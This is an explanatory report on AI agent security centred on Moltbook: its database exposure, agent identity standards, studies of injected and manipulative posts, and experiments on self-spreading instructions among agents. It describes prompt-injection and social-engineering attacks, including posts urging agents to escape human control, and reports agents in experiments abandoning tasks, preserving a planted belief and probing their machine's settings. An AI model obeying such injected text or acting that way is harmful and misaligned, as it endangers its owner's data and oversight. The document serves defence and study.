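Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. Websites that use Supabase often include a database key in their public pages. This is safe if the developer has also set rules for which records a caller may read or change, a feature called row-level security. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave anyone full access to the database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of Moltbook's code.

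The database held about 4.75 million records, including:

- The API keys of about 1.5 million registered agents, along with the codes for claiming and verifying them.
- About 35,000 email addresses, by Wiz's headline figure. Wiz also describes one table with over 17,000 owners and another with 29,631 people who had signed up for a planned product. Those add up to more than 46,000, so some people were probably in both tables or had left no address with the first.
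- 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. Some contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's. Repairing Moltbook's database would do nothing to protect an OpenAI key that someone had already copied.

Visitors could change records as well as read them. The researchers replaced the text of an existing post with a disclosure notice, without logging in. An attacker could instead have inserted instructions for other people's agents to read.

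Moltbook made the repairs in several rounds, finishing just under three hours after Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. By 23:29 it had closed access to the tables of agents and owners, and at 00:13 it closed access to the private messages. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. The researchers then found more open tables, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00. The researchers could no longer restore the post they had edited, so Moltbook deleted it.

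O'Reilly, who had pushed his test skill up ClawHub's download chart a few days earlier, independently found the same flaw. 404 Media reported it in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* before Wiz published its account.

Wiz's findings establish what anyone could have taken. They don't show whether anyone else took it.

### What a stolen key allowed

Someone with an agent's key could have posted, commented and sent messages as that agent, and Moltbook's server would have accepted each request as genuine. Well-known agents were the most valuable targets. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) gives the example of a thief who uses a popular agent's account to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login software.

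Someone who stole the key could have controlled an agent's account on Moltbook, but not the program on its owner's computer or the owner's email and files. To reach those, an attacker would have needed the agent to obey an injected instruction. 404 Media's headline could give the impression that a thief would have controlled the agents themselves.

### Why Moltbook could not tell agents from people

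Moltbook's database linked its 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so one person with a short program could have created any number of accounts.

The site also had no way to check that an agent was an AI. Each post reached the server as text with a key attached, and a model, a script or a person could have sent an identical request. At sign-up, an owner claimed an agent with a public post, which proved that they controlled a social media account that day but was no evidence of who wrote the agent's later posts. Tran (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that any account could have been a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a person's script or a person.

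The ratio shows that the network had far fewer independent owners than accounts. It doesn't quite support Wiz's stronger description of the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots", because it doesn't measure how many posts people wrote themselves or how many of the accounts ever posted.

It is not always clear whether a post should count as a person's or an agent's. A person can dictate a post to their agent word for word, or paste in one that a model wrote.

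### What the remedies can prove

Five kinds of remedy are in use or under discussion. None of them answers all four questions.

| Remedy | Which account? | Which software? | On whose behalf? | Model or person? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token for one service | Yes | Only if the client has identified itself reliably | Only if the token names the user | No | In use |
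| Client registration in MCP | No | Yes, the product but not the individual copy | No | No | Part of MCP; the underlying standard is a draft |
| Signed agent description in Agent2Agent | No | Yes, for the agent that receives the call | No | No | Optional feature since July 2025 |
| Signed web request | No | Yes, usually the company that runs the agent | No | Only if the agent's operator chooses to sign | In use; the standard is a draft |
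| Delegation record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Competing drafts |

#### Short-lived tokens

If Moltbook had issued one-hour OAuth tokens instead of API keys, copied tokens would soon have expired, but a visitor who could still read the database might have copied new ones. Moltbook could also have stored only a digest of each key, which is enough to check a key when an agent presents it.

Most tokens share the main weakness of keys, because anyone who holds one can use it until it expires. NIST recommends proof of possession to prevent this. The client keeps a private key and signs a short proof with it for each request, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. On 15 September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A customer's agent could use tokens that require proof of possession with Wrenpost today if Wrenpost chose to support them.

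#### Client registration in MCP

Suppose the customer uses an assistant called Parcel Pal, also invented. Its developer publishes a short document on the company's website:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://parcelpal.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Parcel Pal",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://parcelpal.example/callback"]
}
```

The document's web address is Parcel Pal's identifier. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), when the assistant asks for access, Wrenpost's authorization server fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly. It also checks that the return address in the request is one of those listed in the document. The customer then sees the name Parcel Pal on the consent page and can approve or refuse.

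Anyone can give the address of a public document, so the return address provides much of the protection. An impostor claiming to be Parcel Pal can't easily collect a code that the server sends to parcelpal.example. The check is weaker for an agent on the customer's own computer, because the server then sends the code to that computer, where another program could be waiting for it. A client can also prove its identity with a private key, but MCP doesn't require it.

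Under the older method, dynamic registration, each installed copy of a client typically got its own identifier. Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers pointed out in August 2025 that an administrator could see hundreds or thousands of unexplained records for one application. Anyone could also flood the server with registrations. MCP now discourages this method, but clients may still use it with servers that support nothing newer.

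The newer method has the opposite drawback. Every copy of Parcel Pal has the same client identifier, so Wrenpost can't use it to single out one customer's copy if that copy misbehaves. According to Flanagan, participants at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, discussed this difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The specification that MCP relies on, Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), was still a draft in July.

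#### Signed agent descriptions

Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets AI agents call other agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent that accepts calls publishes an Agent Card that lists its name, provider, address and capabilities, and explains how callers should log in. Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, providers have been able to sign their cards.

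A signed card mostly helps the caller. If Wrenpost ran its own delivery agent, the customer's agent could check the card's signature before sending it anything. The signature helps Wrenpost much less with an unknown caller. It shows that the card is genuine, but anyone can copy a public card, so Wrenpost would still need proof that the caller is the agent the card describes. As with signed skills, a valid signature also doesn't show that the description is true or safe to follow.

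#### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, has the sender sign each request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says that the agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. Wrenpost fetches the public key, checks the signature and learns which operator sent the request. Until now, sites have mostly identified agents by a label that any program can copy, or by network addresses, which cloud companies share and reassign.

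The signature has to cover the request's domain, but the sender can leave out the path and the body. In a redirection request, the new address is in the body, so if the agent signed only the required minimum, Wrenpost couldn't tell from the signature whether somebody had changed the address. Wrenpost should therefore require a signature that covers the whole request.

The protocol also has no way to revoke a leaked signing key. The operator has to remove the key from its website, and other sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies.

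OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Google signs only some of its requests and advises sites to keep their older checks as the default. An IETF working group adopted the signing proposal on 1 September 2026, more than a year after Cloudflare started using it.

#### Delegation records

A delegation record names the user along with the software that acts for them. For a redirection through Parcelboard, it might contain the following (the layout is invented):

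```
account:       Parcelboard
software:      Parcelboard delivery agent
on behalf of:  Wrenpost customer 20517
may do:        redirect parcel WP-4471
expires:       2026-12-10 18:00
```

Wrenpost could reject a request to redirect any other parcel and would know whom to ask if something went wrong. The records become more complicated when agents hand parts of a task to other agents. Parcelboard's agent might start a second agent to compare delivery times, and the second agent shouldn't inherit the right to redirect anything. NIST mentions one proposal for this, Transaction Tokens, which would pass the details of an authorization along a chain of calls and narrow the authorization at each step.

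No single standard has become dominant. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) describes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, while the one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is working on a third effort, the AI Identity Management System. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) cautions that when the group in charge of OAuth discusses a proposal, that doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

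Work on audit trails is at an even earlier stage. In November the IETF held a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Participants were still debating the scope of a possible working group and were not allowed to present draft solutions.

NIST's project won't soon give Wrenpost a way to establish which agent is calling. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a demonstration of how existing standards could tell agents from people, link agents to users and log their actions. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the demonstration was still only planned in November. The demonstration will start with agents inside companies. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources, the kind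 that call a parcel carrier.

### Proving that a person approved

The hardest question is still whether the caller is a person or an agent. A signed request can show that an agent is calling, but an unsigned one could come from a person or from an agent whose operator doesn't sign requests. NIST says consumer services may struggle to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early.

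For a redirection, Wrenpost can ask the narrower question of whether a person approved the new address. An MCP server can request a confirmation, but the answer comes back through the client, so Wrenpost has to trust that the client showed the question to a person. A separate confirmation with a passkey, which the customer unlocks with a fingerprint or a PIN, would be better evidence, but requiring it for every lookup would be a nuisance.

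Even with perfect identification, Wrenpost couldn't tell whether to act, since the agent may be following an injected instruction. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems will show who is calling but not whether to give them access.

### Accountability and its cost in privacy

The argument for tying agents to people is that somebody has to bear the loss if an agent overspends, leaks a document or redirects a stolen parcel, and a service that knows only the agent can't work out who. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that the US official Doug Cossa wanted identifiers that link agents to people, and that the government had no unified system for them across its agencies.

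Cloudflare makes a commercial version of the argument in a position paper, which Rijo (2026) covers in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The company says that websites increasingly see the agent but not the person behind it, and so end up paying for disputed orders and abuse. It wants users and sites to have the same rights and duties whether or not users act through an agent. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agent traffic, and Rijo notes that the paper gives no figure for its volume.

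Flanagan describes how identifying agents could put their users' privacy at risk. People may use agents to look for a new job without telling their employer, manage an illness or find affordable housing. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing because they may include what the person wants, what limits they face and which decisions they have handed over. If every service received the same identifier for the same person, companies could combine these details into one profile. Flanagan points out that identifying the software needn't identify its user, but the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could still reveal who the user is.

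Recording who owns each agent also creates a privacy risk. Moltbook kept a table linking agents to their owners for accountability, but its data leak included that table, exposing people's names and email addresses.

Some designs are meant to give each service only what it needs. Cloudflare computes its Hashed User ID from a username, separately for each website. Cloudflare says this lets a site act against suspicious accounts without compromising users' privacy. A site could use the ID to block one abusive person without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, and two sites couldn't match their users just by comparing identifiers. Users would still have to trust Cloudflare, which handles traffic for both sites.

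Anonymous credentials let a client prove that it meets some condition, such as having stayed within a request limit, without revealing who is using it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls for an open system of such credentials. Security World Market's *Cloudflare partners with browser firms on privacy protocol for internet* describes a related standard in development, called PACT, which the shopping platform Shopify also backs. These credentials suit sites that want to limit abuse, but they are a poor fit for liability disputes because someone eventually has to identify the user.

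Accountability and privacy conflict less for Wrenpost than for most services, because a carrier already knows where its customers live. Asking which customer wants a redirection reveals little that Wrenpost doesn't have on file, and it helps prevent a thief from stealing the parcel by redirecting it. Wrenpost has much less reason to record why the customer wants the change, or to use an identifier that a pharmacy or an employer could match. For a lookup, it doesn't need to know whether a model or a person is asking.

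## Connecting an agent to a platform it shares with other agents

So far the Wrenpost customer's agent has read text from a carrier, a skill's publisher and the occasional sender. The customer then hears that agents on Moltbook swap advice about late parcels, and tells the agent to join. After signing up through Moltbook's skill file, the agent also reads text written by thousands of strangers' agents.

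The earlier checks don't cover the posts that Moltbook's server passes on to agents. Anyone with an account can write a post, and any post can contain an injected instruction, even if the skill is genuine and its version is fixed. A post can also reach every agent on the platform, while a note on a Wrenpost parcel reaches only one customer's agent.

Posts can also steer agents towards new skills. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Of the 971,325 links extracted from them, 48.4% led to ClawHub. Most links were in direct replies to posts, a pattern the researchers attribute to automated spam. They didn't measure how many agents installed anything, but an agent that installs a skill on another agent's advice skips every check on the skill's publisher and contents.

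Many agents may also act on the same text at almost the same time. From 5 February 2026, Moltbook instructed agents to visit every 30 minutes. If 10,000 agents visit at evenly spaced times, about 330 can read a new post in its first minute, and all of them can read it within half an hour. Suppose someone posts a false warning that a Wrenpost depot is closing and advises agents to redirect their parcels. If one agent in a hundred obeyed, Wrenpost would receive 100 redirection requests in half an hour, each made with a different customer's valid key.

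### How much of the text was harmful

In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts from about 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest by type. It classed 12.88% of all posts as manipulative, meaning they used pressure, false authority or false urgency. It classed another 3.7% as toxic, with insults or harassment, and 1.48% as explicitly malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal credentials. The total harmful share was 18.28%, including a few hundred posts that the model did not sort by type.

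The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts that the model flagged as malicious. Manipulative posts make up 70% of the harmful total, and when the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, their labels differed from the model's most often in that category.

Only some of the malicious posts were attacks on agents. One of the largest groups consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts. Among the attacks, one post offered free access to a Claude model through an outside server, which could have recorded everything the agent sent. Another announced a new skill with a command that would have saved an outsider's file in the agent's skills folder. These attacks appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and trading, so an agent couldn't avoid them by keeping to respectable forums. Agents also discussed malicious skills and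 untrusted code, which were the third most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used pattern matching to look for attacks in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days. They counted 15,915 attacks. They classed 61.5% of these as API injection, apparently text meant to trigger calls to a service. Another 31.9% were social engineering, which works by persuading the reader, and these often urged agents to free themselves from human control. Only 3.7% were prompt injection in the narrow sense of text that tries to override an agent's instructions.

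Zerhoudi and colleagues reported much higher rates of harm:

| Study | Text classified | Method | Harmful | Malicious, or an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model, with expert review of malicious posts | 18.28% | 1.48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Pattern matching | No overall figure | 3.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Similarity to posts that people had labelled | 27.6% | 7.2% |

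The studies cover different periods, and 10a Labs left out comments, but the methods probably matter more. Pattern matching can't distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software gave each text the label of the most similar group of example posts, and those labels seem to reflect the topic as much as the harm. It labeled only 0.22% of political items safe and nearly half of economic items malicious.

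Zhang and colleagues also found that 28.7% of posts touched on safety. That figure includes debates about consciousness and advice on defence, so it isn't a rate of harmful content.

The paper also reports that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average, and concludes that the site's ranking system amplified attacks. However, four posts with 586,000 to 731,000 points each account for more than half of the attack posts' combined score. Another post described a flaw that let an account vote many times at once, so the scores are weak evidence of what interested the agents.

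### Why exposure doesn't show obedience

An agent can read a harmful post and ignore it. 10a Labs measured only what agents might have read, and says it didn't try to measure whether any agent's behaviour changed or any computer was compromised.

Zhang and colleagues examined the replies to attack posts. They classed 4.9% of replies as compliant and 7.5% as defensive (for example, warnings). In another 17%, agents discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. The 4.9% isn't a rate of successful attacks, because an agent can write that it agrees and then do nothing, or carry out an instruction without replying.

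The apparent credential leaks also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents, but didn't report testing whether any of them worked. Some could be examples copied from documentation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 42 possible service keys and login tokens in a far larger collection, which shows how much the count depends on the search patterns. They tested the strings that resembled keys for Amazon, GitHub, Google and Stripe services, and none worked. They couldn't tell whether the others worked, often because nothing showed which service a key belonged to. Some keys were several days old when they checked, so the owners may have cancelled them.

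Some posts documented failed attacks. In fifteen of them, the same attack tool stopped with the same error because its operator had left out a required setting.

### One person running many accounts

People have used "coordination" to describe at least three different things on Moltbook: one person running many accounts, many agents following the same file, and agents influencing one another. These can look alike in the data but need different remedies.

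There is strong evidence that people ran several accounts each. Moltbook's exposed database listed about 88 agents per owner. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns on 31 January, both run from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. One campaign published 4,999 posts in one minute. The other included posts with fake system messages meant to make agents upvote and follow. Together the campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about a sixth of those 10a Labs classed as harmful. Without them, the share of posts classed as harmful would have been about 15.6%.

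Zhang and colleagues estimate that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination consistent with shared control. They looked for identical posts, similar names, matching hours of activity and agents that replied to themselves. Some of these signs are convincing, such as a family of 141 accounts with numbered names, but others have innocent explanations. An agent that replies to itself needn't share an owner with any other agent, and agents with different owners will be active at the same times if they follow the same schedule. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted an identical request to create cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times. One person may have run them all, but separate owners who wanted the tokens could have copied the same text.

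### How much of the activity was human

Moltbook had no way to check whether agents wrote the posts, so their authorship is also disputed. 10a Labs cites an estimate that people may have influenced most of the active accounts, though that influence could be as slight as an owner giving the agent a personality. DW reports that a few posts came from people trying to market products.

Agents were most active during North American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that most owners were using their agents interactively. It could also mean the agents ran on computers their owners switched off at night.

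The best evidence against human authorship is speed. According to DW, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have written them. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 16 seconds before a post's first comment, which supports his argument. The speed rules out people typing most comments, but it doesn't show that a language model composed them, because a simple script can post just as quickly. Just over half of the comments were exact copies of standard texts, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

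The dispute over authorship hardly matters to an owner worried about injected instructions, because an instruction is equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it. It matters more for claims that agents formed a society of their own.

### Many agents following the same file

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that much of the common behaviour of agents on Moltbook was scripted, whereas the technology writer Azeem Azhar, quoted by DW, argued that communities and norms had formed there without a script. Moltbook's update file contained a checklist of things for agents to do. The researchers recovered 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, identified six changes and compared the site's activity before and after each one.

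Moltbook had thousands of forums, but 63.4% of posts went to "general". Every sample command for posting in all 41 copies named that forum. Agents with different owners and models could therefore make the same choice without reading one another's posts.

Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed, and posts fell by 48%. It also told them to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

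Every agent got the new instructions at about the same time, so these comparisons have no control group, and something else could have caused part of each change. The fall in posting is large and fits the new instruction well, but the rise in upvotes is small enough that chance or other changes to the site could explain it.

The same effect could cause trouble for Wrenpost even without an attack. If its own skill told agents to check every parcel on the hour, its server would receive a surge of requests each hour from the agents of unrelated customers.

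### Agents influencing one another on Moltbook

There is much less evidence that agents passed instructions to one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because each agent that adopts it passes it on. They searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for successful examples.

Removing a large cryptocurrency spam campaign left the researchers with about 700,000 posts. A keyword search reduced these to 35,000, and a language model classified about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start such a chain. The researchers then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

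In the most prominent attempt, accounts asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation, and some apparently did. Seven accounts, posting at suspiciously regular intervals, wrote most of the messages, and when they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too. The instruction seems to have spread from the original accounts to some readers, but no further.

Crustafarianism, a mock religion with its own website and skill, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, who may have told their agents about it. Agents other than the main promoter made fewer than ten posts containing its installation instructions.

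Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus spread successfully on Moltbook. They searched for explicit phrases about spreading a message, so they could have missed a subtler mind virus. Still, the forum invitation, though a harmless request, is some of the best published evidence that Moltbook agents obeyed a stranger's post.

### Experiments on how ideas spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or were on its fellowship programme, also ran controlled experiments. In one, six agents worked together on a software project. The researchers gave one agent a belief to promote and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as converted if its notes at the end clearly advocated the belief.

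Harmless beliefs, such as a passion for whales, spread in nearly all the models tested. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some converted Gemini agents abandoned their project and wrote files to preserve the belief. In 1 of 20 runs, they also probed the settings of the machine they were on. Beliefs spread less when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through an intermediary.

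A second experiment more closely resembled how agents interact on a large network. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Each agent that had adopted the idea then met new agents. The researchers used software to repeatedly revise the messages they had planted and keep those that spread best. Four of the messages were requests to take an action, ranging from saving an advert to deleting a user's files, and all four spread.

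How often an agent passed the message on depended heavily on where it had saved it. OpenClaw agents have a file of standing instructions that the program loads into the system prompt. Agents that had saved the message there passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. For the message to spread, each agent must pass it to more than one new agent on average, so it would need to meet at least two new agents at the 55% rate and at least six at the 17% rate.

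Ideas often changed as they spread. After several meetings, one message about American dominance had become a note about how agents depend on Linux computers.

Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the message even when the researchers put it in the agent's standing instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. These comparisons may favour some models, because the researchers refined the messages on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

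On a local copy of Moltbook, however, the same methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message. Only one version, tested on Gemini 3 Flash, had moderate success, and it relied partly on ordinary malware, an installation script that rewrote the agent's standing instructions. Agents had to run that script, so a ban on installing software would have stopped it.

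### What an agent's owner can do

An agent on Moltbook has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta from the start. It reads untrusted content in posts, and it can send information out by posting. The owner can remove only the third part, access to private data.

The Wrenpost customer should therefore use a separate agent for Moltbook, with its own account and an isolated folder. This agent shouldn't have the Wrenpost key or access to the customer's email. If it finds useful advice about late parcels, the customer can read the advice and decide whether to pass it to the parcel agent. The two agents shouldn't communicate directly, because that would undo the separation.

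The Moltbook agent also shouldn't install anything that another agent recommends, and the customer should enforce this with a permission rule. The agent can report the skill's name to the customer, who can then check the publisher and read the files as with any other skill.

None of the Moltbook studies tested separate accounts or a ban on installation. The case for them rests on how permissions work. Papadopoulos and colleagues did test several other measures in their experiment with pairs of agents:

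- A short warning in the agent's standing instructions, explaining that some ideas try to spread themselves and that the agent shouldn't pass them on, stopped all four harmful messages. The researchers then tried more than 150 new messages against Haiku 4.5 agents with the warning, and none got past the first agent. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the other agent to delete the message.
- Telling agents that they were talking to others on a social network made them warier and reduced the spread substantially.
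- Giving agents a task also reduced it, mainly because agents that had adopted the message got distracted and forgot to pass it on. An agent could still have carried out the harmful action before then.
- Giving agents a detailed personality didn't protect them. One that was playing a pirate adopted a harmful message in character.

The warning takes almost no effort to add, so the customer should add it. But the tests used messages that openly asked to be passed on. An instruction to send one parcel to a new address doesn't need to spread, and the warning might not stop it.

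The customer could also stop the agent from editing its own standing instructions. The gap between 55% and 17% suggests that this would help, although the researchers didn't test it.

### What the platform can do

The changes to Moltbook's instruction files provide some evidence about limits and moderation. Zerhoudi and colleagues usually compared the seven days before a change with the seven days after it:

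| Change | Date in 2026 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | 31 January | No visible effect |
| At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | 8 February | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" forum | 14 February | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
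| A maths puzzle before a post becomes public | 25 February | Posts rose by 160%, and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |

The limit on new agents probably doesn't explain the whole fall in their activity, although it looks like the clearest success. Posts per new agent barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the supposed maximum of 3. Nearly all of the fall was in other actions, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the 20 comments that the rule allowed. Comments across the whole site also collapsed that week, so something else was probably reducing them.

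The daily numbers overstate the effect of the cryptocurrency rule because total posting fell as well. The share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The puzzle failed badly as a check, though some of the extra spam may have come from Moltbook relaxing its rules on following other accounts at the same time. The puzzle was supposed to keep people out, but 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model.

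In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents seem to respond when an instruction is in the text they act on. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion and the March advice to post less were both just sentences in a file, and posting fell after each. That doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. An attacker with a script can ignore the file, so a platform needs limits that its server enforces. If Moltbook's server had accepted only one post a minute from each account, the burst of 4,999 posts would have taken one account about three and a half days. The attacker could still have used more accounts, so the platform would also have to limit accounts per owner.

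Moltbook's users did almost no moderation themselves. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received a downvote. The ten accounts that posted the most content classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. They produced 20.5% of all such content, which suggests that suspending a few accounts could remove much of it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend limits on the most prolific accounts and automated detection that sends suspect posts to human reviewers, but they didn't test either.

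A platform also needs a way to stop agents quickly when a harmful post starts to spread. It can delete the post, suspend the accounts or cancel every agent's key, as Moltbook did after its database exposure. Cancelling keys cuts agents off from the site, but it doesn't remove instructions they have already saved on their owners' computers. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that if many agents have adopted a message, owners may have to reset most of them at once, because any agent that isn't reset could pass the message back to the others.

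Moltbook could instead have put a stop notice in its update file. Agents visited every 30 minutes, so some wouldn't have seen the notice for half an hour, and an agent under an attacker's influence might have ignored it. Nobody has published a test of how quickly any of these methods would work. Services such as Wrenpost shouldn't rely on them, and could set their own limit on redirections and pause for human review when requests suddenly rise.

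### Moltbook after its sale to Meta

Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that when Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March 2026, it said the site's team would join its Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to start there on 16 March. Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and said it wanted to offer secure services of that kind.

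Moltbook was still running in late 2026, but its rapid growth had ended by the spring. The site claimed 2,888,068 registered agents on 29 April and 2,895,874 on 6 June, an increase of 0.3%. Human owners had verified only about 7% of them.

The studies by 10a Labs, Zhang and colleagues, Zerhoudi and colleagues, and Papadopoulos and colleagues all use Moltbook data from before 19 March. Their figures cover the site's chaotic first weeks, and an agent that joined in December could encounter a higher or lower proportion of harmful text. The Wrenpost customer would have to read the current skill file and rules, and would still be wise to send an agent with access to nothing valuable.
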